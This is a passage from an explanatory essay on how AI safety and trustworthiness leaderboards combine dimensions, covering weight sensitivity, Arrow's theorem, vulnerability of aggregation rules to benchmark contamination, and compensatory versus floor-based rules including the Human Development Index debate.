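Let *r* be the total weight on robustness, spread evenly over its three dimensions, with the rest spread evenly over the other five. If *R* is a model's robustness mean and *O* its mean on the others, the composite score is

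*S* = *rR* + (1 − *r*)*O*

Llama-2 trails GPT-3.5 by 9.8 points on robustness and leads by 9.5 on the rest. If *r* is the weight on robustness, they tie when 9.8*r* = 9.5(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = 9.5/19.3, or about 0.49. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tie at about 0.59. Llama-2 therefore ranks first when robustness has less than 49% of the weight, GPT-3.5 ranks first between 49% and 59%, and GPT-4 ranks first above 59%.

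Equal weights put *r* at 0.375. If DecodingTrust had treated robustness as one dimension of six, *r* would be 0.167, and Llama-2's lead over GPT-3.5 would grow from 2.3 points to 6.3. One of Steinle's examples gives robustness 60% of the weight, which puts GPT-4 first by about 0.1 points, but GPT-3.5 would rank first if that weight were 58%.

How easily Llama-2 loses its lead depends on which weight changes. The weight on robustness would have to rise by 12 percentage points to overturn that lead. A smaller change is enough for machine ethics, on which Llama-2 scored 40.6 and GPT-3.5 scored 86.4. If its weight rises from 12.5% to 17% and the other seven dimensions share the rest equally, GPT-3.5 takes the lead. An evaluator who tested only the weight on robustness might therefore think Llama-2's lead was fairly safe.

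### Newer evaluations

Researchers have tested the weights of at least one current safety leaderboard, their own. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) evaluated 121 language models on nine dimensions, including privacy, fairness, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and over-refusal, on which a model scores well if it answers harmless requests. The published ranking uses a plain average, but they also wrote six sets of weights for different users. The healthcare profile, for instance, emphasises privacy and freedom from hallucination (making things up), and the coding-assistant profile emphasises secure code and robustness to hostile inputs.

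Among the top 15 models, the winner changed in four of the six profiles, and switching from one profile to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. GPT-4o moved 13 places between its best and worst profiles. It had the highest privacy score of any model, 91.1, but scored only 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks.

Deniz and colleagues also tried 10,000 random sets of weights. The resulting rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.775 with the equal-weight ranking, so about 11% of pairs switched. They conclude that a model's broad tier is stable but its place within the tier isn't. The 11% is lower than the 27% partly because it compares each random set of weights with an average set, while the 27% compares users with definite and different needs, such as a hospital and a software company.

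The result for ImpactBench is mixed. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines 26 benchmarks to measure how language models affect the people who talk to them. It scores ten models separately on showing helpful behaviour and avoiding harmful behaviour. Its main results count every test conversation equally, so benchmarks with more test items have more influence. The Stanford Taxonomy supplies 109 of the 349 items on harmful behaviour, or 31% of the weight. If the 25 benchmarks with such items counted equally, its share would fall to 4%.

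After this change, all ten models kept their ranks on helpful behaviour. On avoiding harm, GPT-5.6 Terra stayed first and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed last, but GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B swapped sixth and seventh places. In all, four of the 45 pairs of models switched order.

Terra and Luna were nearly tied on helpful behaviour, at 75.1% and 74.9%, and removing either of two benchmarks reversed their order. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the gap. This interval includes zero, so the order of the two models was uncertain even before any change to the weights.

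The main ranking of four models in *CogArena* stayed the same under four sets of weights. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. They scored whether an agent finished, how accurately it performed, and whether its responses showed patterns typical of people. This isn't a test of trustworthiness either. One set of weights counted only the human-like patterns, and none gave them less than 40%, so the comparison covers only some of the possible weightings. The gaps in score were also large, at least 7.5 points between adjacent models under every set.

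The choice of which sessions to count did change the order. Many sessions ended too early to show much about the agent's behaviour. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged over all sessions, the model Qwen3-VL scored 26.4 and came last. When they counted only sessions with enough data, it scored 48.3 and overtook GPT-5.4 nano. This choice was the most important decision, and a sensitivity test that varies only the weights would have missed it.

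Results between these extremes are common. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents run an online shop, compares seven models under three sets of weights. Only the fifth and sixth models, whose scores were 0.014 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, changed places.

Some evaluators publish a composite score without running such a test. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance and safety of AI-controlled robots, gives its four dimensions 25% each as a "neutral default" and leaves the sensitivity analysis to future work. Until that is done, a buyer can't tell how much the ranking depends on the choice of equal weights.

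### Why some rankings are stable

Differences between two models explain most of this variety. Let *d*ᵢ be model A's lead over model B on dimension *i*, negative where B is ahead. A ranks above B when

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ > 0

If A is behind B on no dimension and ahead on at least one, A has the higher weighted total for any positive weights. This is called dominance, and it means that disagreements over positive weights don't affect how the two rank against each other.

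Near-dominance has almost the same effect. In Deniz and colleagues' scores, the 122-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 beats the 35-billion-parameter version on eight of the nine dimensions. The smaller one leads by 0.1 points on safety alignment (refusing harmful requests and the like). If the other eight dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the smaller model wins only when safety alignment gets more than about 93% of the total weight, which hardly anybody wants.

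A small change in the weights can reverse the ranking of two models when each has large leads on different dimensions. If model A leads model B by *d*ᵢ on dimension *i* and by *d*ⱼ on dimension *j*, moving a share *e* of the total weight from *i* to *j* changes A's overall lead by *e*(*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ). For example, GPT-4o averages 78.0 on the nine dimensions and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averages 76.3. GPT-4o is 42.7 points ahead on privacy and 48.1 behind on resisting jailbreaks. Moving two percentage points of weight from privacy to jailbreaks reduces GPT-4o's lead by 0.02 × 90.8, or 1.8 points, which is more than its 1.7-point lead.

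A narrow gap alone therefore doesn't make a ranking fragile. The two Qwen models have closer average scores than GPT-4o and its rival (1.1 points apart against 1.7), but the Qwen order is far less sensitive to the weights. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from a leaderboard that prints only the averages.

Crossing profiles are likely when dimensions are negatively correlated. Sha and Zhao prove that if two sets of scores have a correlation of *ρ*, no composite of them with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + *ρ*)/2) with both. In Deniz and colleagues' data, the models that resist jailbreaks best tend to refuse more harmless requests, and the correlation between the two scores is −0.39. The limit is then 0.55, so a composite of those two dimensions must be a poor guide to at least one of them. BBH and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.96 and therefore a limit of 0.99,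 so averaging them loses almost no information and their relative weights hardly matter.

### Which weights deserve a test

Random weights can exaggerate how much rankings change, because they include many that nobody would defend. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026), on positioning, navigation and timing systems, notes this about its own analysis, which draws every set of weights with equal probability and so includes sets that put most of the weight on one category.

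If all sets of weights for *n* dimensions are equally likely, the probability that every dimension gets at least *t* of the total weight is (1 − *nt*)ⁿ⁻¹. For DecodingTrust's eight dimensions and a minimum of 2%, that is 0.84⁷, or about 30%. In the other 70% of draws, at least one dimension gets less than 2% of the weight. Sha and Zhao's 38% comes from the same kind of draw with six tests, and in about a fifth of those draws a single test gets more than half the weight. Their 12% and 19% are better guides for people who broadly agree that all six tests matter.

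These percentages are shares of an imaginary population of users that the researcher chose, not probabilities that a ranking is wrong. Real hospitals could each choose a weight for robustness in the DecodingTrust example and spread the rest evenly over the other dimensions. If their robustness weights all fell between 30% and 45%, Llama-2 would rank first for all of them. If the weights ranged from 40% to 65%, each of the three models would rank first for at least one hospital.

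How much a ranking changes also depends on what counts as a change. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) distinguishes cases where nearby weights produce only minor swaps from cases where they produce very different orders, and defines a separate measure for whether the winner stays the same. A hospital buying one chatbot needs the top-ranked system to stay the same, while a regulator trying to identify the worst tenth of systems can ignore swaps at the top.

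Instead of drawing weights at random, an evaluator can set limits on them and report only the comparisons that hold for every weighting within those limits. This is simple to check because a weighted sum is linear in the weights, so the worst case always lies at a corner of the permitted range. Suppose each of Deniz and colleagues' nine dimensions must get between 5% and 20%. GPT-5 averages 81.8 and Llama 3.3 70B averages 74.0. The weights least favourable to GPT-5 put 20% each on over-refusal, privacy and robustness to unfamiliar inputs, 15% on safety alignment and 5% on each of the others. GPT-5 still leads by 2.2 points with those weights, so anyone who accepts the limits should accept that it ranks higher.

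Gemini 3 averages 80.6, slightly below GPT-5. Within the same limits, some weights put Gemini 3 ahead by up to 2.7 points, so the evaluator would leave this pair unranked. The result is a partial ranking, which may frustrate a buyer who needs a single winner. Ratings of AI developers, such as the AI Safety Index, could use the same method.

People who disagree about exact weights may find it easier to agree on limits for them. If the limits are very wide, the evaluator can rank only pairs in which one model dominates or nearly dominates the other. Narrowing them enough lets the evaluator rank almost every pair, but a user whose priorities fall outside the limits then has no reason to accept the result.

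## What does social-choice theory prove about combining dimensions?

Leaderboard designers could try to avoid choosing weights by ranking the models separately on safety, privacy and fairness, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. They would then not have to decide how many points of fairness make up for a point of safety.

Social-choice theory is the mathematical study of rules like this. It usually deals with people choosing between candidates or policies, but its theorems hold for anything that produces rankings. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applied it to AI by treating each test as a voter and each model as a candidate.

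The theory's most famous result is an impossibility theorem, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. Arrow listed conditions that one might expect a reasonable rule to meet and proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule meets them all. The table gives the conditions as they apply to a leaderboard, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). Each rule in the last column breaks one condition and meets the other four.

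| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings the dimensions turn out to give | Majority voting, used only where the rankings can't produce a cycle |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting on each pair of models |
| Weak Pareto | A model that is better than another on every dimension ranks above it | Listing the models alphabetically |
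| Non-dictatorship | No single dimension settles every comparison in which it separates the models | Ranking on safety alone and using the other dimensions to break ties |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each dimension | Counting how many rivals each model beats |

### Why the conditions conflict

Suppose three dimensions rank three models like this.

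| | Safety | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Majority voting across dimensions can fail to put any model first. When models A, B and C are compared on safety, fairness and privacy, A can beat B on safety and fairness, B can beat C on safety and privacy, and C can beat A on privacy and fairness. Each model then loses to another on two of the three dimensions. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

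Independence leaves little room for a rule that avoids the cycle. If the rule treats all dimensions alike and all models alike, it can settle a two-to-one split in only three ways. It can side with the majority, which produces the cycle, side with the minority, which reverses it, or declare a tie. Declaring a tie works for the table above, where all three models would tie, but it fails if safety gives the order A, B, C, privacy gives B, A, C and fairness gives A, C, B. Here A and B split two to one, so they tie, and so do B and C. A and C should therefore tie as well, but A is ahead of C on every dimension, so the Pareto condition requires A to rank higher.

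Giving some dimensions more votes than others doesn't help either. The standard proof calls a group of dimensions "decisive" if the leaderboard always puts one model above another when every dimension in the group does. By the Pareto condition, all the dimensions together are decisive. Now split any decisive group into two parts. Let the first part rank the models A, B, C, let the second rank them B, C, A, and let any dimensions outside the group rank them C, A, B. Both parts put B above C, so the leaderboard must too. It then has two options:

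- It can put B above A, although only the second part does so.
- It can put A level with B or higher. A then also ranks above C, although only the first part puts it there.

Either way, the overall ranking of one pair of models agrees with one part, even though all the other dimensions rank that pair the opposite way. By independence, this would hold wherever the third model ranked, and a further step extends it to every pair. That part is therefore decisive on its own. Repeating the split leaves a single decisive dimension, which is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

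### How a losing model can change the winner

Benchmarks that combine rankings usually give up independence. A common rule is the mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the tests. If no models tie on any test, it ranks models in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that adds up pairwise wins.

Suppose three dimensions rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and a model earns one point for each rival it beats on each dimension. A earns 6 points by beating both rivals on three dimensions. B earns 7 by beating C on those three and both rivals on the other two. C earns 2, so B wins. If C is removed, A beats B by three dimensions to two.

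C is worse than B on all five dimensions, so no buyer with positive weights would prefer it to B. Yet including C determines whether A or B comes first, because it gives B five extra wins and A only three. The company that makes B would therefore have a reason to release C, perhaps as a cheaper and slightly weaker version of B.

Strictly, Arrow's condition applies when the rankings change but the set of models doesn't, and the win count violates it there too. If C's results worsen enough to put it below A on the last two dimensions, A rises to 8 points and overtakes B, even though A's and B's results haven't changed.

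Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both problems in data from HELM, a large set of language-model evaluations. They treated accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters. For questions about world history, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on these measures, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than any of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, because Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. They also found cycles in 51 subjects. For example, on formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures. They searched for cycles across many combinations of models and measures, so finding them in 51 subjects doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic.

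Some people would willingly give up independence. Suppose A leads B on privacy and B leads A on safety. If ten other models score between them on privacy and none does on safety, A's lead is probably the more substantial one, but a rule that compares only A and B can't take those other models into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument about the 2000 US presidential election. Independence requires that Bush and Gore be ranked without regard to what voters thought of Ralph Nader, although he was on the ballot. The argument is weaker for leaderboards, because a company can fill the gap between two models with its own entries.

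### Using scores instead of rankings

Voting rules ignore how far ahead a model is on a dimension. Arrow left this out on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, nobody can say how much stronger one person's preference must be to offset another's opposite preference. For dimensions, this would mean that there is no ratio for trading one off against another.

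According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen instead took the theorem to show that rankings contain too little information for good social decisions. The Nobel Prize press release credits him with showing how assumptions about comparability affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) counts assessing inequality and poverty as part of social choice, and these tasks resemble scoring a chatbot more than an election does.

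If the scales are fixed in advance and the scores are comparable, a weighted sum with positive weights meets the equivalents of all five conditions. It ranks models without cycles, whatever their scores. A model that is better than another on every dimension gets a higher total. The order of two models depends only on their own scores. A large enough lead on other dimensions can outweigh a small lead on any one dimension.

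Numerical scores aren't enough by themselves to avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose system A scores 95 on safety and system B scores 90. An evaluator using a different unit and a different zero could write the same results as 60 and 10, or as 51 and 50. If the unit and zero can be changed separately for each dimension, the scores can only be used to tell which system is ahead on each one, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

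A weighted sum needs a common unit. Moving a dimension's zero point adds the same amount to every model's total and doesn't change the ranking, but stretching its scale changes the trade-off ratios, as min-max normalisation did earlier. Assuming comparable units therefore means assuming a trade-off ratio, which is the judgment that voting was supposed to avoid. The scales also have to stay fixed when models are added or removed, which they don't under min-max normalisation.

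The geometric mean is a partial solution. It multiplies the scores together, each raised to the power of its weight, so changing the unit of one dimension multiplies every model's result by the same number and doesn't change the ranking. But each dimension needs a meaningful zero. A model that improves from 95% safe answers to 97.5% has raised its successes by less than 3% but halved its failures, so the evaluator has to decide which of the two to count. Someone also still has to choose the weights.

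Philosophers of science have had a similar debate. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) recounts Thomas Kuhn's argument that scientists can reasonably give different weights to the values they use to judge theories, so no unique algorithm picks the best theory. *Theory choice and social choice* (Okasha, 2011) treats these values as voters, so that Arrow's theorem applies, and argues that Sen's remedy can work in science. One of its examples is statistical model selection, where researchers trade a model's fit to the data against its simplicity. Under a common rule, the Akaike information criterion, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by at least one. That exchange rate comes from a single agreed goal, predicting new data. A trustworthiness score has an equally firm basis only if its users agree on which harms they want to prevent and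 how serious each one is.

### How unstable real benchmarks are

Arrow proved that a rule must fail for some possible set of rankings, which leaves open how often real benchmarks run into trouble. Zhang and Hardt measured this for 18 benchmarks, eleven that combine rankings and seven that average scores. They gave each benchmark two numbers:

- Diversity is how much the tests disagree about the ranking, from 0 if they all agree to 1 if their rankings are as unrelated as random ones.
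- Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move after changes that ought to be irrelevant. A computer searched for the most disruptive changes, so the figures describe bad cases, and even worse ones may exist.

Zhang and Hardt tested benchmarks that combine rankings by ranking the top fifth of the models, then adding weaker ones chosen to disturb the order. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half the length of the table. Benchmarks with more diverse tests tended to be more sensitive to the added models. The correlation was 0.61 when they measured sensitivity by the share of pairs that switched order, and 0.50 when they used the largest move.

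For the benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in each test with random ones. This moves every model's score towards what it would get by guessing but, on average, doesn't change which model is better at that test. Diversity and sensitivity were even more closely related in these benchmarks, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77.

This second experiment in effect changes the tests' weights. If a share *α*ⱼ of the answers on test *j* stays intact, each model's score *s*ⱼ becomes *α*ⱼ*s*ⱼ plus the same constant for every model. Averaging these scores gives the same ranking as a weighted sum with weights proportional to the *α*s. Since the computer could randomise about 99% of a test's answers, it could make one test count a hundred times as much as another, which few people would call irrelevant. With milder noise, which at most halved a test's influence, 13%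 of pairs of models still switched order on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and one of its top 100 models moved by about 45 places.

Evaluators add dimensions to a trustworthiness score to detect what other tests miss. Zhang and Hardt's results suggest that the dimensions that add the most new information also make the ranking depend most on the weights or, under a voting rule, on which models are included. An evaluator can get a very stable ranking by testing the same thing several times, but that ranking will cover only one dimension.

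### When majority voting works

Majority voting keeps independence, so a weaker sibling can't help a model overtake a rival. It can produce cycles, but some patterns of rankings make them impossible. The best known is single-peakedness, where the models can be placed along a line so that each dimension's ranking peaks at one position and falls in both directions from there. For example, the models might be ordered by size, with the smallest ranked highest on speed and the largest ranked highest on accuracy. Of any three models, the middle one is then never ranked last of the three on any dimension. In Condorcet's cycle every model is last on one dimension, so the cycle can't arise.

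Gordienko and colleagues looked for this pattern and two others. In the second, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each dimension ranks one group entirely above the other. In the third, no two dimensions disagree about more than one pair of models. The first two patterns guarantee a complete majority ranking when the number of dimensions is odd, and the third guarantees one whenever there are three or more dimensions.

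Each of the three benchmarks in the table used three measures and between three and nine systems at a time. HELM compares language models on accuracy, speed and output length. PMLB compares classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories, on accuracy and two kinds of robustness. OpenML compares classifiers on accuracy and two kinds of computing time.

| Benchmark | At least one of the three patterns | Complete majority ranking | One system beats every other |
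|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 5% | 50% | 76% |

Majority voting therefore often works even where none of the patterns holds, and it is better at finding a winner than at producing a full ranking. Cycles may rarely be a problem for a hospital choosing one chatbot from a shortlist. PMLB is probably the closest of the three to a trustworthiness score, because it includes robustness.

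Public leaderboards rank far more systems, and these patterns become rarer as the number of systems grows. With three measures on HELM, 93% of comparisons among three models were single-peaked, but only 23% of those among nine were. Chance could account for much of the 93%, since three random rankings of three models are single-peaked 78% of the time.

Whether majority voting gives a complete ranking depends as much on the choice of measures as on the number of models. When Gordienko and colleagues used three measures of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched the answer, majority voting always gave a complete ranking. With two measures of accuracy and one of efficiency it did so 99.94% of the time, and with one of accuracy and two of efficiency 81% of the time. The 99.94% figure is high largely because the two nearly identical measures of accuracy outvote efficiency whenever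 they agree, which is worrying because efficiency then hardly affects the ranking.

If there is no complete ranking and no overall winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. The user then chooses from the shortlist according to the application's priorities, which still requires a judgment about trade-offs.

### Which rule is hardest to exploit?

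The choice of voting rule can greatly change a ranking. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2023) applied several rules to GLUE, an older language benchmark that compared 30 systems, including a human baseline. Humans ranked 15th by average score but second when the rule counted only first places, because they were best at several tasks. On the harder SuperGLUE benchmark, humans ranked first under three of the five rules.

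Rofin and colleagues also started with two random systems on GLUE and added the rest one at a time. The order of the original pair changed about eight times on average under the Borda count and three times under Copeland's rule, which scores a system by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. Under the plain average, the order never changed. These figures can't show which ranking is right because, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, no correct ranking exists to check the rules against.

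Another reason to prefer one rule to another is that it is harder to cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compared training a model on a benchmark's own questions to bribing voters. Each test is a voter that ranks the models, and training on the test moves a model up that ranking. They calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training on a test always produces a perfect score.

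Under a plain average, the developer starts with the tests that have the most room for improvement. Suppose the leader averages 80 over ten tests and the developer's model averages 70, so it trails by 100 points in total. If it scores 40 and 50 on its two worst tests, perfect scores on those two would add 110 points and put it first. Under the mean win rate, a first place won by 50 points counts no more than one won by half a point, so the developer usually has to win many more tests.

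| Aggregation rule | MMLU (57 exam subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Majority voting on pairs | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

The table gives the share of tests that the developer of a typical model would have to buy. The differences between methods can be much smaller for models already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach first place by buying five tasks or fewer if scores were averaged, compared with 0.5% under the mean win rate and 0.3% under majority voting.

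Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of tests to buy is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because they solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks with standard software.

The mean win rate looks best in this comparison partly because the set of competing models is fixed. A developer who finds it impractical to train on most of the tests might instead be able to enter a second, weaker model, as the maker of model B did. In 2025, HELM's developers adopted mean scores for a new leaderboard, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared. Win rates therefore make more sense for an evaluator who worries mainly about contaminated training data than for one who worries about companies entering many models.

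### Are dimensions like voters?

In an election, each person gets one vote because people have an equal claim to be heard. Dimensions have no such claim, though ignoring one such as robustness may wrong the patients who use Alder. Unlike the number of citizens, the number of dimensions depends on the evaluator. An evaluator who splits robustness into three dimensions, as DecodingTrust does, gives it three votes. "One dimension, one vote" is therefore a choice of equal weights, and is no more democratic than a plain average. An evaluator can also give some dimensions more votes than others by counting a measure's ranking several times, as Gordienko and colleagues point out in *Beyond Arrow*.

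The condition against dictators also loses much of its moral force when it is applied to dimensions instead of people. A person whose preferences always prevail leaves everybody else without a say. A leaderboard that ranks on safety and uses the other dimensions only to break ties has a dictator in Arrow's sense, but it could suit a product whose only serious risk is physical injury. It would be a bad fit for Alder, because a lead of 0.1 points on safety would outweigh any number of leaked records. The problem in that case is the trade-off, which might be just as bad under a rule without a dictator.

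The Pareto condition applies naturally to dimensions, since it only requires a leaderboard to rank a model above any other that it beats on every dimension. But it assumes that the list of dimensions is complete. A model that is better on everything the laboratory tested may still be worse for the environment.

Whether a rule needs to satisfy unrestricted domain depends on when the evaluator chooses it. Arrow was looking for a procedure that could be fixed before anyone knew the preferences. A public leaderboard needs much the same thing, because it has to rank models that don't exist yet. A hospital that compares three chatbots once, with all the results available, needs an answer only for those results. Critics of Okasha's argument made the related point that a scientific criterion may be able to rank rival theories in only a few ways. Okasha replied to them in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific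 Rationality*.

The biggest difference is comparability. Arrow doubted that anyone could compare the strength of two people's feelings. Alder's managers can decide how many points of fairness they would give up for a point of safety at their own hospital without comparing minds. They can then use a weighted sum, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

Arrow's theorem rules out a neutral procedure that turns any set of rankings into a leaderboard without a contestable choice. Arrow himself called his conditions "value judgments", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and an evaluator who drops one of them is making a value judgment too. Some rules are still better than others. Listing models alphabetically is indefensible, while majority voting can work well for choosing from a shortlist and poorly for ranking a hundred models. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem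 to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that a good procedure needn't meet all of Arrow's conditions, and the same reply works against the claim that all leaderboards are meaningless.

The mathematics does not determine who should choose the rule or the trade-off ratios. A single hospital can use its own rule and ratios, but hospitals that disagree may have to share a ranking. The voters are then people with different values, as in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, and Arrow's theorem applies in its original form to their rankings of the models.

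## When should weakness in one dimension fail a system outright?

A weighted sum can rank a system first even though it scores very low on one dimension. Suppose a laboratory scores two chatbots from 0 to 1 on safety, privacy and fairness. System X scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and system Y scores 0.65 on all three. Four common aggregation rules, with equal weights, give these results.

| Rule | X | Y | Better system |
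|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.65 | X |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.65 | Y |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.65 | Y |
| Floor of 0.5 on every dimension | fails | passes | Y |

Any floor above 0.2 and up to 0.65 has the same effect. A higher one would fail both systems.

The arithmetic mean, like any weighted sum, counts a lost point of fairness the same at every level, so X would keep its lead until its fairness score dropped below 0.15. This compensatory rule makes sense when the harms are similar and fall on the same people. It is harder to justify if a fairness score of 0.2 means that recent immigrants get wrong doses, because all patients benefit from X's better privacy but only the immigrants are harmed.

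Under the geometric mean, high scores still make up for low ones, but less and less as the low score falls. With equal weights, one point on dimension *i* is worth *x*ⱼ/*x*ᵢ points on dimension *j*, so for X a point of fairness is worth 4.5 points of safety, while for Y it is worth one. People who choose this rule hold that a weakness matters more the worse it gets, and that nothing can make up for a score of zero, since it makes the mean zero.

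Under the lowest-score rule, high scores elsewhere cannot make up for the weakest dimension. NIST similarly says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Applied strictly, the rule would tie a system that scores 0.2 on all three dimensions with X, even though X dominates it. An evaluator can break such ties by comparing the next-lowest scores.

All three rules belong to one family, the power means:

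*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* = 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. X and Y tie at about *p* = 0.84, so lowering *p* slightly from 1 is enough to put Y first.

Anyone who sets a floor believes that people shouldn't have to accept less than a certain level, whatever they get in exchange, but that ordinary trade-offs are fine above it. Rights have much the same structure. Floors also have the practical advantage of needing no common scale. A laboratory can require that a chatbot leak personal data in at most 5% of attempts without deciding how a point of privacy compares with a point of fairness. The lowest-score rule does need a common scale, because the way scores are normalised determines which is lowest.

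### The Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched from one of these rules to another for its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person in each country. The index was the arithmetic mean of the three rescaled indicators until 2010, and has been their geometric mean since then (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. Under the new formula, a given gain raises a country's index most when it comes in the country's lowest-scoring indicator.

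The economist Martin Ravallion objected by working out what the new formula implied about the value of a longer life. Income enters the index as a logarithm. If *y* is income per person, *L* is life expectancy, and *y*₀ and *L*₀ are the values that score zero, the extra income that makes up for one lost year of life expectancy is approximately

*y* × ln(*y*/*y*₀) / (*L* − *L*₀)

Where income is barely above *y*₀, the logarithm is close to zero, and so is the value of a year of life. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, put it at $0.51 for Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, which was less than 0.3% of average income there. In the richest countries it came to about $9,000, or roughly 10% of income. If a policy in Zimbabwe raised annual income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year, the index would go up. (Under the arithmetic mean,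 a year of life would have been worth the same share of income in every country.)

UNDP wanted to make it harder for countries to offset a weak dimension with strong ones. But Zimbabwe's weakest dimension was income, so under the formula extra income raised its score a great deal and extra years of life raised it very little.

Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, so these figures aren't values. In his view, the trade-offs show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries, and societies can value other things besides capabilities. In his rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) asked why UNDP had changed the formula if trade-offs didn't matter, since how far one dimension can replace another is a question about trade-offs. Ravallion seems to have the stronger argument. On Rodríguez's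 reading, the formula implies that, as a matter of fact, 52 cents a year adds more to a Zimbabwean's capabilities than a year of life does, which is very hard to believe.

The change had a much smaller effect on the published results. Rodríguez calculated that it lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average from 64.1% of the world average to 62.3%, and the two formulas rank countries in nearly the same order. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Ravallion's preferred alternative, an index devised by Satya Chakravarty, has more sensible trade-offs but less sensible rankings. Zambrano traced each problem to particular axioms and showed how to build an index without them. UNDP has kept the geometric mean, which Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* still listed as the formula in 2025.

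A reader who only wants to compare countries can perhaps accept strange trade-offs. They matter more to a minister who uses the index to choose between policies, or to an AI developer who trains a model to raise its score. On the fairness scale used for Alder, a chatbot with an accuracy gap of 19 percentage points scores 5. Narrowing the gap to 18 points would double that score to 10, which in a geometric mean with equal weights would offset a fall in safety from 90 to 45.

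### Conditions that can't replace one another

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, reject compensation on principle. They ask when somebody doing high-stakes work, such as a doctor or lawyer, has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer from an AI system, and they give three conditions:

- Epistemic humility: the system communicates the limits of its competence.
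- Epistemic access: users can inspect, question and contest its answers.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice: the system doesn't discount what particular people know or say because of who they are.

Karnatak and colleagues call these conditions non-fungible, meaning that a system can't make up for falling short on one by exceeding the requirement on another. They draw on Elizabeth Anderson's view that some values differ in kind and can't be reduced to a single score. They go through the three ways of meeting two conditions and failing the third, and find a different defect each time. In an audit of résumé-screening models, for example, the models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of racial comparisons, even though only the names on the résumés differed. Letting recruiters inspect and challenge the rankings would expose that bias but wouldn't remove it. A system that lets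 users check its sources may also sound far more certain than those sources justify.

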